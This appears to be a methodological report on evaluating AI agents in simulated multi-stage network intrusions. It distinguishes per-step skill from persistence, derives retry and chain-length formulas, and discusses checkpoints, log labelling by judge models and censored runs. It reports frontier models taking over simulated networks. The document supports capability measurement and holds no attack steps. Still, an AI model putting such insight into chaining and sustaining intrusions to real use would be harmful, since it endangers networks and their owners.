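# Separating persistence from per-step security skill in multi-stage intrusion evaluations

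## Two explanations for a better result in a simulated intrusion

In a multi-stage intrusion evaluation, an AI system tries to carry an attack on a simulated computer network from initial access to a final objective, such as control of the whole network. AI companies, government institutes and universities run these tests to estimate how much of a real attack a model could complete without human help. Scores have risen quickly. A newer model may score higher because it is better at each individual action, or because it keeps going through more actions and setbacks before an error ends its attempt. Reporting only how far each model got does not distinguish between these explanations.

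### The parts of an evaluation

The system under test is an agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. On each pass through the loop, the model writes a command, and the scaffold executes it on a machine in the test network and returns the output. The network is a cyber range, a simulation that researchers build to test attacks safely. A run is one attempt at the whole task, from a fixed starting state until the agent succeeds, gives up or reaches the end of its budget.

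One well-known range is The Last Ones, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built to imitate a corporate network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives its size as roughly 20 machines in four subnets, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to takeover of the network. A step here is one required stage of progress, which may take a single command or hundreds. Steps depend on one another. An agent cannot move from one machine to the next before it has working access to the first, and a password that turns up early may matter only much later. (Usage varies: Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCyberRange*, gave their agents equal "step budgets", in which a step is a single action by the agent.)

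The token budget is the total number of tokens (words or fragments of words) a model may read and write during one run. AISI allowed 100 million on The Last Ones. A model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is far smaller, so long runs rely on compaction, which shortens the agent's history so the run can continue. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, the smallest context window among the models was 200,000 tokens, and whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary the model had written. A summary can leave out a detail that a later step depends on.

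An isolated security challenge demands less of an agent than a range does. In the usual format, called capture-the-flag or CTF, the agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a given target and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, which ends the run. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt in its comparison of such narrow tasks, a fortieth of what it allowed on the range. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that a range exercise also requires the agent to form a plan for an abstract objective, exploit the kinds of weakness that occur in real networks, and chain those exploits together. A range score therefore mixes the ability to perform the steps with the ability to connect them.

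### Skill and persistence

Per-step skill is the chance that one attempt at a step succeeds when the agent has the correct information and starts from the correct state. Persistence is the agent's ability to keep making progress over a long run by recovering from failed attempts, keeping track of what it has found, and using its remaining budget.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, include a fairly clear example of both greater skill and greater persistence. In one scenario, the agent had to analyze a modified server program and gain access through a flaw in it. Earlier models had done this only when the evaluators supplied certain technical details of the program. GPT-5.3-Codex worked out those details unaided, which is a gain in skill. In another scenario, the agent had to keep control of a machine over unreliable connections. OpenAI considered the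 attack path itself "relatively straightforward". The hard part was repeatedly guessing, waiting and checking which connections still worked. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI saw do this reliably, an improvement in persistence.

Both successes counted toward the same total. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 range scenarios, against 8 for its predecessor GPT-5.2-Codex, while the two models scored the same on professional-level CTF challenges. Skill could still have risen considerably, so the equal CTF scores don't justify attributing the range improvement to persistence alone. OpenAI's CTF score estimates how often at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that solves a challenge in 30% of single attempts will solve it at least once in 12 about 99% of the time, so doubling its single-attempt success rate to 60% would add only about one point. The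 server-program scenario suggests that skill did improve somewhat.

A later result has the same ambiguity. Irregular, a company that tests AI models on security tasks, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On multi-stage scenarios that call for planning, adaptation and recovery from intermediate failures, average success rose from 27% to 59%. On isolated challenges the differences were smaller:

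| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Isolated: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Isolated: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Better persistence would produce this pattern, but better skill alone might too, because small failure rates at single steps accumulate over a chain, and GPT-6 Astra had no failures left in two of the three isolated categories. AISI faced the same ambiguity when an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, stalled partway through The Last Ones. AISI wrote that GLM-5.2's progress curve could not show whether the model lacked the security ability for a particular step or the capacity to sustain planning and execution over a long task.

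### Why the distinction matters

The two explanations predict different results on tests that nobody has run yet, such as longer chains. An agent that has learned to perform a step that used to stop it will do better on a longer chain with similar steps, but not obviously elsewhere. A more persistent agent should do better on long chains of many kinds. A broad gain in skill also helps more as chains get longer, so the informative test is a long chain of steps that both models already perform well in isolation. On that chain, the skill explanation predicts little difference between the models, while the persistence explanation predicts a difference that grows with every added step.

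Some evidence suggests that agents fail for different reasons on longer tasks. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), Deng, Liu and colleagues analyzed 200 failed runs and sorted the failures into capability gaps, such as a missing tool or a malformed command, and complexity barriers, such as lost information or effort spent on the wrong path. Capability gaps accounted for 68% of failures on tasks of one to three steps, while complexity barriers accounted for 79% on tasks of five to ten steps. But the short tasks were web challenges and the long ones were attacks across a corporate Windows network, so the tasks differed in more than length.

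Persistence and skill also affect results differently as the token budget grows. A persistent agent can use extra tokens to make more useful attempts, while an agent that repeats itself or loses its place gains little from them. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that a larger budget typically led to longer exploration and more chances to recover on Cybench, a set of CTF challenges, but brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive benchmark. A more skilled agent does better even on a small budget because it needs fewer attempts, but its lead may shrink as a larger budget gives a less skilled but persistent agent time to retry.

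A generous budget can hide a large difference between models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published in December 2026, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, a harder range. Their end-to-end success, the share of runs that reach the final objective, was therefore equal. But the median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). A 20-hour limit would have made the two models look very different. The times don't show why the newer model was faster. It may have failed less often at each step or spent less time on unproductive paths.

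Defenders complicate the forecast further. The Last Ones has no active defenders and does not penalize an agent for setting off alerts, as AISI noted in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, so a failed attempt only uses up tokens. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, which GPT-5.3-Codex failed, an agent that trips too many defenses at once is temporarily locked out. Such a rule hurts an agent that succeeds by trying many times more than one that usually succeeds at the first attempt. But a defender may also cut a connection or shut down a machine, which makes the ability to recover more valuable. Extrapolating from an undefended range to a defended network therefore requires knowing the agent's persistence, its per-step skill, and how the defenders respond.

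### The other meaning of "persistence"

In computer security, "persistence" is already a technical term. It means that an intruder has arranged to keep access to a compromised machine even after a restart or the loss of a stolen password. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attacker behavior, lists it as a separate tactic.

*CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's ability to keep its access separately from the initial break-in. Each of the 203 core tasks starts with the agent holding limited access to an already compromised machine. The evaluators then withdraw the original credentials, restart services or reboot the machine, depending on the task, and check whether the agent still has access. With three attempts per task, the agents tested succeeded on between 27.6% and 44.8% of tasks.

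These figures provide little evidence about whether an agent can keep track of its work through a long run. An agent could install durable access expertly and forget an hour later which machine it had used. When a range includes durable access as one of its steps, the ability to carry out that step counts as per-step skill. Both senses of persistence can appear in the same paper. Liu and colleagues list persistence, in the security sense, among the operations that their ranges require, and use "sustain progress" for something close to the other sense. From here on, persistence always refers to the agent's progress through a run.

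### Planning, memory and recovery

Several abilities fall between persistence and per-step skill, and researchers have classified them differently. Deng and colleagues put planning and memory together under complexity barriers. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) has five categories: context retention, state management, planning together with error recovery, accurate tool use, and real-time responsiveness. Neither scheme is wrong, but two studies of the same runs can reach opposite conclusions if one counts planning as skill and the other counts it as persistence. Every study therefore has to state how it classifies these abilities.

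This report defines skill as acting correctly from a correct state, and persistence as reaching and keeping that state over a long run. The state includes both the condition of the network and the information available to the agent. In a doubtful case, one can imagine an evaluator stopping the run just before the failure and restoring everything the agent should have had by then. If the agent would still tend to fail, it lacks skill at that step. If it would now tend to succeed, the cause is at an earlier step, and may be either a skill failure, such as poor reconnaissance, or a loss of persistence, such as forgetting a result.

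Planning involves both skill and persistence. Choosing the next action with all the relevant information at hand is skill. Allocating effort over the run, including deciding to abandon a path that is not working, is persistence. This differs slightly from the classification used by Deng and colleagues, who attribute 16% of the failures they studied to premature commitment, in which an agent pursues one path without adequate reconnaissance. Most such cases would be failures of persistence here, because the agent never gathered the information it needed. If an agent had the information and still chose badly, that would be a failure of skill here, but Deng and colleagues would still count it as a complexity barrier. Their broad division between complexity barriers and capability gaps has experimental support. Giving agents a way to estimate the difficulty of a task reduced the rate of complexity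 barriers from 58% to 27% and left the rate of capability gaps unchanged.

Memory is part of persistence, and it belongs to the agent as a whole because the scaffold manages much of it. *CyberFactory* (2026) compared ways of handling an agent's history with the same scaffold and time budget, and compaction gave the best results. On tasks with more than 40 tool interactions, it raised single-attempt success by 8.5 percentage points, and failures from an exhausted context window fell by 11.7 points. A developer can therefore improve persistence without retraining the model. Compaction can lose information, however. In simulated campaigns against a network with its own AI defender, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) found that countermeasures to this loss reduced it but did not eliminate it, and concluded that long campaigns need a record outside the context window.

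Recovery is the hardest of the three to classify, because a retry involves both abilities. Noticing that an attempt has failed and getting back to a point where another is possible takes persistence, while making the new attempt work takes skill. According to Constantin, the models on Zero Energy built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Writing a tool that the current step requires takes skill, whereas returning to the task after a tool has broken, without losing track of the attack, takes persistence.

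An evaluator can also do some of the recovery for the model. When Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, the agent sometimes stopped before solving a challenge, often because it asked for hints or gave up, and Irregular then restarted it from where it had left off. Restarting is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do at its best, but it removes giving up as a cause of failure. A comparison with a second model is therefore fair on this point only if the evaluator restarted that model too.

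## How step success, retries and chain length combine

The simplest model of a multi-stage intrusion is a chain of n steps that an agent must complete in order. Every step has the same step completion rate, p, the share of runs reaching the step that eventually complete it. Success at one step does not affect the chance of success at another. The chance of completing the whole chain is then p^n.

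Small changes in the per-step completion rate, p, have a large effect over a long chain. Over the 32 steps of The Last Ones, a p of 95% gives an end-to-end success rate of 19%, while 98% gives 52% and 99% gives 72%. (These figures and the other worked examples below illustrate the arithmetic and do not describe any real agent.) AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 in 10 for an earlier version. If all 32 steps were equally hard, p would have risen from 96.3% to 98.4%, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would double the score.

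The formula also works in reverse. If an agent completes a chain of H steps with probability s, then p^H = s, and taking logarithms gives the horizon formula of Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a per-step completion rate (p) of 95%, a chain of about 13 steps has an even chance of success (s = 0.5). That length rises to about 34 steps at 98% and 69 at 99%. When p is high, halving the per-step failure rate roughly doubles the length.

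Sinha and colleagues assume that the accuracy of a step is constant and independent of the other steps, and that the model never corrects itself, so a single error fails the task. They offer the formula only for intuition, and in their own experiments accuracy fell as the task went on. The assumption about self-correction is easy to relax because p here counts completion after any number of attempts, so an agent may fail several times within a step and still pass it.

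In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a continuous version that measures a task's length by the time a human would need. In this version the hazard, which is the chance of failing at a given point after surviving so far, is constant, so doubling the length squares the chance of success. Ord found that this roughly fitted results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and took the fit as a hint that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. But a constant hazard is compatible with any amount of recovery within steps, because an agent that fails often and usually recovers can have the same p as one that rarely fails.

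### Adding retries

With retries, p depends on two probabilities. Per-step skill, q, is the chance that one attempt from a correct state succeeds. The recovery rate, r, is the chance that a failed attempt is followed by another usable attempt at the same step.

Suppose an agent arrives at a step. With probability q it succeeds at once. With probability (1 − q)r it fails but gets another usable attempt, which puts it back where it started, with the same chance p of eventually completing the step. Therefore p = q + (1 − q)r × p, and solving for p gives:

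p = q / (1 − (1 − q)r)

If r is 0, the agent gets one attempt and p equals q. If r is 1, the agent always gets another attempt and eventually completes every step, provided q is above zero and the budget never runs out.

Budgets do run out, so a second version allows at most m attempts per step. The agent always makes a first attempt. It reaches a second with probability (1 − q)r, a third with the square of that probability, and so on. Each attempt it reaches succeeds with probability q. Adding up the first m terms gives:

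p = q(1 − ((1 − q)r)^m) / (1 − (1 − q)r)

Assuming a fixed number of attempts per step is a simplification. A real token budget covers the whole run, so an agent that retries heavily on early steps has fewer attempts left for later ones.

### Two ways to reach the same score

An agent with q = 0.8, r = 0.5 and no limit on attempts completes 88.9% of the steps it reaches, and its end-to-end success over 32 steps is 2.3%. A successor could raise end-to-end success to 45% through either better recovery or greater skill. Increasing r to 0.9 with q unchanged raises the step completion rate to 97.6%, while increasing q to 0.952 with r unchanged raises it to 97.5%.

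End-to-end success therefore cannot show which quantity changed. Counting the steps completed in each run would not help either, because p is almost the same for both successors, so their runs would stop at each step about equally often.

The success rate of first attempts would show the difference, since it is 80% for the persistent successor and 95% for the skilled one. Ten runs by either would reach about 220 steps, each with one first attempt. If those attempts are independent, the standard error is below three percentage points, small beside the 15-point difference. The same ten runs would probably include four or five complete attacks for each successor. The evaluator can also measure r directly as the share of failed attempts that lead to another usable one, which is 90% for the persistent successor and 50% for the skilled one.

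Limiting the number of attempts separates the two successors as well:

| Attempts allowed per step | Original agent | Successor with r = 0.9 | Successor with q = 0.952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 21% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 16% | 44% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 38% | 45% |
| No limit | 2.3% | 45% | 45% |

With one attempt per step, the persistent successor does no better than the original agent. The skilled successor reaches nearly its full score with two attempts per step.

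These results depend on the model's assumptions, though multiplying the steps' completion rates requires very few of them. If each step has to follow the one before, the runs that complete a step are the runs that reach the next. The product of the 32 completion rates, each measured among the runs that reach that step, then equals the share of runs that finish, even if the steps are unequal or their results are correlated. Errors arise when an evaluator replaces the 32 rates with one average, takes them from separate tests of each step, calculates them from q and r, or extrapolates to a different chain.

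### Unequal steps and alternative routes

Using an average completion rate for unequal steps overestimates end-to-end success, because a single hard step lowers the product of the rates much more than it lowers their average. Suppose an agent completes 31 steps at 99% each and one at 30%. Its average rate is 96.8%, which would give 36% success over 32 steps, but its true end-to-end success rate is 22%.

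When steps differ in difficulty, a narrow improvement can also look broad. If the agent's completion rate at the hard step rises from 30% to 62%, its end-to-end success rises from 22% to 45%. An evaluator who assumed that all steps were equally hard would conclude that the completion rate at every step had risen from 95.4% to 97.6%. They would then expect a similar gain on a chain without the hard step, but the agent's success on that chain would not change.

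Results for the earlier version of Mythos Preview weakly suggest that the steps are not equally hard. AISI reported an average of 22 completed steps across its ten runs. If p is set to match the three runs that completed the chain, the equal-step model predicts an average of about 18. Runs would get further than predicted if the hardest steps came late in the chain, but with only ten runs the difference could also be chance.

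When steps differ in difficulty, evaluators have to compare first-attempt success rates step by step. A more persistent agent reaches more of the late steps, and if those are harder, its overall first-attempt rate falls even though its skill is unchanged.

Alternative routes usually distort the estimate in the opposite direction, because the formula treats every step as compulsory. If an agent can pass a stage in either of two independent ways, each with an 80% chance, its chance of passing is 96%, so a calculation based on one route underestimates success. Routes can also differ in length. If 45% of runs succeed by a 20-step route but the evaluator assumes 32 steps, the estimate of p will be 97.5% instead of 96.1%. Sinha and colleagues list this among the limits of their own controlled task, since real tasks may have several correct plans and the number of actions depends on the plan.

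### Errors that surface later

The retry model assumes that an agent knows immediately when an attempt has failed. But some errors stay hidden, such as an incomplete map of the network that looks finished. The agent does not retry after such an error because it sees nothing wrong, so r has no effect.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, derived a formula for this case. A system checks the result of each step, keeps the first one that passes, and gives up after R rejections. Let ρ be the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt, and α the highest share of accepted results that are wrong. The chance that all N steps end with a correct result is then at least:

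[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N

More retries shrink ρ^R, the chance of running out of attempts, but leave α unchanged. If 1% of accepted results are wrong and the agent never repairs them, success over 32 steps cannot exceed about 72%, however many attempts the agent gets. An estimate that counts every accepted result as correct is therefore too high.

Hidden errors also lead evaluators to blame the wrong step. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find where the error began in 95 failed runs, most of them attempts to answer research questions. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before an error became visible was 67% of the run's length. On a 32-step chain, that would put a typical error near step 6 and its symptom more than 20 steps later. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence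 against the error before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it.

Automated diagnosis has the same weakness. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a tool that looks for the decisive error in the runs of coding agents. When the tool chose the wrong action, 81% of its choices were too late, by an average of 14.5 actions. If errors are placed too late, completion rates will look too high at the early steps and too low at the later ones. First attempts at a later step will also underestimate q, because the agent was not starting from a correct state. An improvement in reconnaissance could even look like greater skill at lateral movement, a later step.

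### Retries that repeat the same mistake

The retry formulas give every attempt at a step the same chance of success. If an agent failed because it misunderstood the step, it may make the same mistake again, in which case the formulas overestimate p. Suppose the persistent successor succeeds in 80% of first attempts but only 40% of later ones, with r still at 0.9. Its step completion rate is 95.7% and its end-to-end success is 24%, compared with 45% under the formula.

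Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, uses separate success rates for first and later attempts. One coding agent solved 76.1% of a set of software problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, it would have solved 98.6% within three. The observed figure implies that each later attempt had only an 11.3% chance of success. Yang attributes the drop to the failed attempt remaining in the model's context and misleading it.

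At least part of the shortfall may simply arise because the problems left after the first attempt are harder. Yang found a similar shortfall for an agent that started afresh each time, with no earlier failures in its context. It solved 33.2% of problems at the first attempt and 49.5% within five, whereas five independent attempts at the first-attempt success rate would have solved 86.7%. Yang attributes this shortfall to differences in difficulty. The close fit to the first agent's results does not favour either explanation, because Yang chose the success rate for later attempts to match those results. The cause makes no difference when predicting p, since later attempts succeed less often than first ones under both explanations. However, an evaluator who wants to improve the agent needs to know the cause, because clearing the context helps only if the context is contributing to the shortfall.

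The formula can also underestimate p if a failed attempt tells the agent something useful that makes later attempts better than the first. Evaluators can check for this by recording success separately for first, second and later attempts. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) offers a more formal test. It models a run as a series of moves between states that ends in success or fatal failure, and tests whether the next move depends only on the current state or also on the one before. The retry formula is a small model of this kind, and if the earlier state matters, a single q and a single r are not enough. The paper validates the method on controlled traces and leaves raw records from standard agent benchmarks for later work.

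### Good runs and bad runs

Step results may also be correlated within a run. Suppose half of an agent's runs begin with thorough reconnaissance and then have a 99% chance of completing each step, while the other half begin badly and have a 90% chance. The average is 94.5%, which would imply that 16% of runs complete all 32 steps. In fact 38% do, and almost all of those began well. Such positive correlation makes the simple estimate too low because failures cluster in runs that would have failed anyway.

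There is strong evidence, at least outside security, that errors within a run are correlated. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. A wrong action made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. That figure covers everything after the mistake, so it does not estimate r, which concerns a single failed attempt. Rahman and colleagues also found that recovery depended on the task and on feedback from the environment, so a value of r measured on one range may not hold on another. Correlation also means that 220 first attempts from ten runs carry less information than 220 independent ones, so a standard error that ignores it will be too small.

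*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) instead concludes that positive correlation between steps lowers success on long tasks, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. One of the models tested, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the simple formula predicts 33%, but the model completed only 22.2%. However, if the average completion rate per step stays the same, correlation raises the chance of completing every step. With two steps at 90% each, independent results give 81%, while perfectly correlated results give 90%. Harder steps in the longer tasks, or an error rate that rises during the run, would explain the shortfall better. The tasks did not differ only in the number of steps, since average success across the ten models was no lower on tasks of over two hours (52.1%) than on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours (50.5%).

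Differences between tasks have the same effect as differences between runs. If agents complete each step 99% of the time in half of all tasks and 90% of the time in the other half, average success is 63% at 10 steps. Extrapolating from that at a constant rate gives 22% at 32 steps, but the true average is 38%. The hazard seems to fall with length, although it is constant in every task. Ord warned of this in 2025. In February 2026, after new curve fits by Gus Hamilton, Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that hazards probably do fall. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) then proved that this inference does not hold, because if tasks differ in difficulty, the same curve of success against length can come from hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

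Repeated runs of the same task help show whether differences in success lie between tasks or between runs. In the example, average success at 32 steps is 38% in both cases, but two runs of the same task will both succeed 26% of the time if the difference lies between tasks, because an easy task is easy on both occasions, and 14% of the time if it lies between runs. Zhao used such pairs to reanalyze public data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and they did not establish a falling hazard for any model. Faults in the test infrastructure can also bias this method toward a rising hazard, because runs launched together may share a fault that makes their results agree more often. Pairs of runs from different batches avoid that problem.

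## Setting checkpoints and measuring success at each step reached

To calculate a step's completion rate, an evaluator has to know which runs reached that step and which completed it. Evaluators can track this through checkpoints, which are observable evidence that the agent has completed a step. They decide what counts as this evidence before the run, because knowing how a run ended can easily bias their judgment of its earlier steps.

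*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates most of the procedure. It compares ten models on DeepRed, a set of ten CTF challenges from HackMyVM, a site that distributes deliberately vulnerable machines for practice. Each model attempted each challenge three times, with a limit of 60 actions per run. No agent had fully solved any of the ten challenges in preliminary tests, so counting solved challenges would have given the evaluators almost no information.

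### Choosing steps and evidence

Al-Kaswan and colleagues took their checkpoints from public solutions to the challenges. Each checkpoint is an outcome, such as identifying a service, recovering credentials or gaining initial access, and an agent gets credit for reaching it with any tool. Public solutions are convenient, but they may leave out intermediate reasoning, cover only one of several routes, or describe several actions as one.

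Merging two steps into one checkpoint shortens the chain and lowers the measured completion rate. If an agent completes each step 90% of the time, the merged checkpoint has a completion rate of 81%. Completion rates and chain lengths from two ranges are therefore comparable only if their designers divided the attacks at a similar level of detail. When two models are compared on the same range, a coarse division affects both alike but hides which steps they differ on.

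The most reliable evidence is the state of the network. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu and colleagues looked for markers on each machine. For tasks that required full control, the markers had to be in an area that only an administrator can reach, which separated partial from full compromise. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed a private objective on every machine in the attack chain and verified it with a separate program rather than accepting an agent's claim of success.

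Some steps consist of understanding something and leave no such trace. Reverse engineering, the task of working out what a compiled program does, includes steps of this kind. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) divides that task into eight stages. It applies fixed rules to the agent's tool calls and their output to determine whether the agent completed the mechanical stages, such as producing the correct answer. It uses a language model to judge only the stages that require comprehension. In an intrusion test, the designer can often avoid the problem by replacing a checkpoint such as "understands the network layout" with the first action that would be impossible without that understanding.

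### Skipped and reordered steps

Real runs do not always follow the expected order. Benkraouda and colleagues calculate two measures of progress, and illustrate the difference with three runs over their eight stages:

| Run | Stages completed | Coverage | Unbroken depth | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4a | 4/8 | 4/8 | No |
| B | 1, 3, 4a | 3/8 | 1/8 | No |
| C | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 4/8 | 2/8 | Yes |

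Coverage counts every completed stage, while depth counts only those completed before the first missed stage. Run C solved the task with the same coverage as run A but half the depth, because it skipped the stages that involve understanding the program.

How to treat a gap depends on its cause. If the design of the network makes the missing step unavoidable, the agent must have completed it and the label is wrong, so the evaluator should credit the step. If the agent found another route, that route needs its own sequence of checkpoints. Al-Kaswan and colleagues recommend this, although they did not need it themselves because each DeepRed challenge has a single route. If the step turns out to be optional, the evaluator should remove it from the chain. When agents may complete several steps in any order, the evaluator can treat them as one stage that ends when all of them are done. A run then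 reaches a step when it has completed everything that step depends on.

Uncorrected gaps in the checkpoint record quickly distort measures of depth. A judge that randomly misses one in ten completed checkpoints would record an unbroken chain in only 59% of the runs that completed every step of a five-step attack.

### Labelling the logs

The log of one run can be too long for a model to judge in one piece, so DeepRed uses two models. One summarises the log, and the other uses the summary to mark each checkpoint on a list as passed or failed. To make the agent's intentions easier to follow, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down its reflections and plans every five actions, and the summariser receives these notes.

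Al-Kaswan and colleagues first tested whether people could apply the checkpoints consistently. Four raters labelled 60 runs, two raters to a run, without knowing which model had produced it. The first runs took several hours each and later ones less than an hour. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

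Correcting for chance agreement is important when models fail most checkpoints. The ten models tested in DeepRed completed about 18% of checkpoints on average, so a judge that always answered "not completed" would be right about 82% of the time but have a kappa of zero. The human raters reached an average kappa of 0.78.

The best automatic combination reached 0.72, with Gemini 3 Flash writing the summaries and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging them. The same judge reached only 0.38 with summaries from GPT 4.1 Nano, and −0.26, worse than chance, with summaries from Grok 4.1 Fast. A poor summary can evidently remove or distort the evidence before the judge sees it. Because 0.72 is the highest score among 12 combinations tested on the same runs, it probably slightly overstates how well that combination would do on new runs.

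*PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) avoided summaries by giving the judge tools to search the full log, which averaged 138 tool calls. Measured against human experts, the best judge scored 0.83 on F1, which penalises both false positives and missed positives, while a random judge scored 0.49. Some judges inspected a handful of entries and concluded that an event had never happened. Others misread security terms or invented requirements, and more specific wording corrected these errors. Repeated gradings by the same judge largely agreed, so a majority vote among them would not have removed the mistakes.

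*Reveree* uses software to remove the answer and any sign of success from the log before the judge reads it, and requires the judge to cite a specific point in the log, with a short quotation, for every checkpoint it credits. One expert independently labelled 15 runs and agreed with 88.3% of the verdicts on comprehension stages and all 60 verdicts on the other stages. The judge was stricter than the expert in six of the seven disagreements. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how well agents respond to intrusions, averages the scores of three judges from different developers. Its weighted kappa against one expert was 0.94, and its judges were also slightly too strict.

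An evaluator comparing models needs to check the judge's agreement with human reviewers separately for each model. If the judge misses more of one model's completed steps, perhaps because that model explains its actions less, the error looks like a difference in ability. The human check of DeepRed included only two of the ten models in the final comparison.

### Why average progress misleads

The best model in DeepRed, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed an average of 35% of checkpoints, and the weakest completed 5%. These averages rank the models but cannot show where runs end. Suppose two agents each make 20 runs at a five-step attack:

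| Step | Agent A: runs completing it | Agent A: completion rate | Agent B: runs completing it | Agent B: completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 80% | 20 | 100% |
| 2 | 13 | 81% | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 10 | 77% | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 8 | 80% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 6 | 75% | 0 | – |

Each agent completed 53 steps in total, an average of 2.65 per run, but their completion rates among the runs that reached each step differ. Agent A loses about a fifth of its remaining runs at every step and finishes 30% of the time. Agent B reaches step 4 more often than Agent A but has never completed it. A small improvement at every step would help Agent A finish more often, while Agent B cannot finish until it can complete step 4.

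The table alone does not separate skill from persistence. Agent A's steady losses could come from a low chance of success per attempt or from poor recovery. Agent B may lack the skill for step 4, may have missed a necessary detail at step 1, or may always run out of budget at the same point.

The later rates are also uncertain, because they come from fewer runs. Agent A's 75% at step 5 is six runs out of eight, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 93%. Agent B's zero is not conclusive either, since an agent that passes a step 20% of the time will fail 13 times in a row about 5% of the time. Evaluators should therefore publish the counts along with the percentages.

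Published results show the same problem with averages. GPT-5.5 compromised an average of 31.7% of the targets in the eight ranges of AgentCyberRange. But Liu and colleagues found that the best agents took almost the whole network in some of these ranges and got no further than the entry point in others. In *Reveree*, OpenAI's Codex model had the highest average coverage of nine models (62.1%) but the lowest share of solved tasks (44.7%).

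### Later steps and surviving runs

Only runs that get past the early steps provide evidence about the later ones, and those runs are not a random sample. In the earlier example, where good runs pass each step 99% of the time and bad runs 90%, the completion rate starts at 94.5%. No run improves, but the rate rises to 98.6% by step 32 because almost all the bad runs have ended.

Measuring step 2 only on the runs that reach it can make a better model look worse. Suppose half of an agent's runs start with good reconnaissance, and these always pass step 1 and then complete step 2 90% of the time. The other half start badly prepared. Only 20% of them pass step 1, and half of those complete step 2. Overall, 83% of the runs that reach step 2 complete it. Now suppose a new model raises the badly prepared runs' pass rate at step 1 from 20% to 80% and changes nothing else. The share of all runs that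 complete both steps rises from 50% to 65%, but the completion rate at step 2 falls to 72% because more of the badly prepared runs reach it.

Comparisons are safest at steps that nearly all runs of both models reach. At later steps, the evaluator can compare runs that reached the step in a similar state, for example with the same credentials and a similar share of the budget left, if the log records both.

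### Runs that end at the budget limit

If a run exhausts its token budget while working on a step, its outcome on that step is unknown, because it might have completed the step with more tokens. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. Suppose that of 20 runs that reach a step, ten complete it, four give up, and six exhaust their budgets. The completion rate is 50% if the six count as failures and 71% if the evaluator leaves them out. It would be 80% if all six had gone on to succeed.

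*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) treats the problem statistically for models' answers to mathematics questions. An answer can end correctly, end incorrectly, or still be unfinished at the token limit. At each length, the method estimates the chances that a still-unfinished answer will end there correctly or incorrectly. An answer cut off at the token limit is censored, so it contributes information only up to that limit.

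The same reasoning applies to a step in a range. In the example, suppose eight runs complete the step within their first 5 million tokens on it, and six of the other 12 then exhaust their budgets. In the next 5 million tokens, two of the remaining six complete the step and four give up. The estimated chance of completing the step within 10 million tokens is 8/20 + 12/20 × 2/6, or 60%. Excluding the six censored runs gives a higher figure because it removes slow runs but keeps all the fast successes.

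The calculation assumes that censored runs would have done as well as the runs that continued. This is doubtful in an intrusion test, because a run that struggled earlier reaches the step with fewer tokens left and is more likely to run out there. The 60% may therefore be too high. The evaluator can see how serious the problem is by recording how many tokens each run has used when it reaches each checkpoint.

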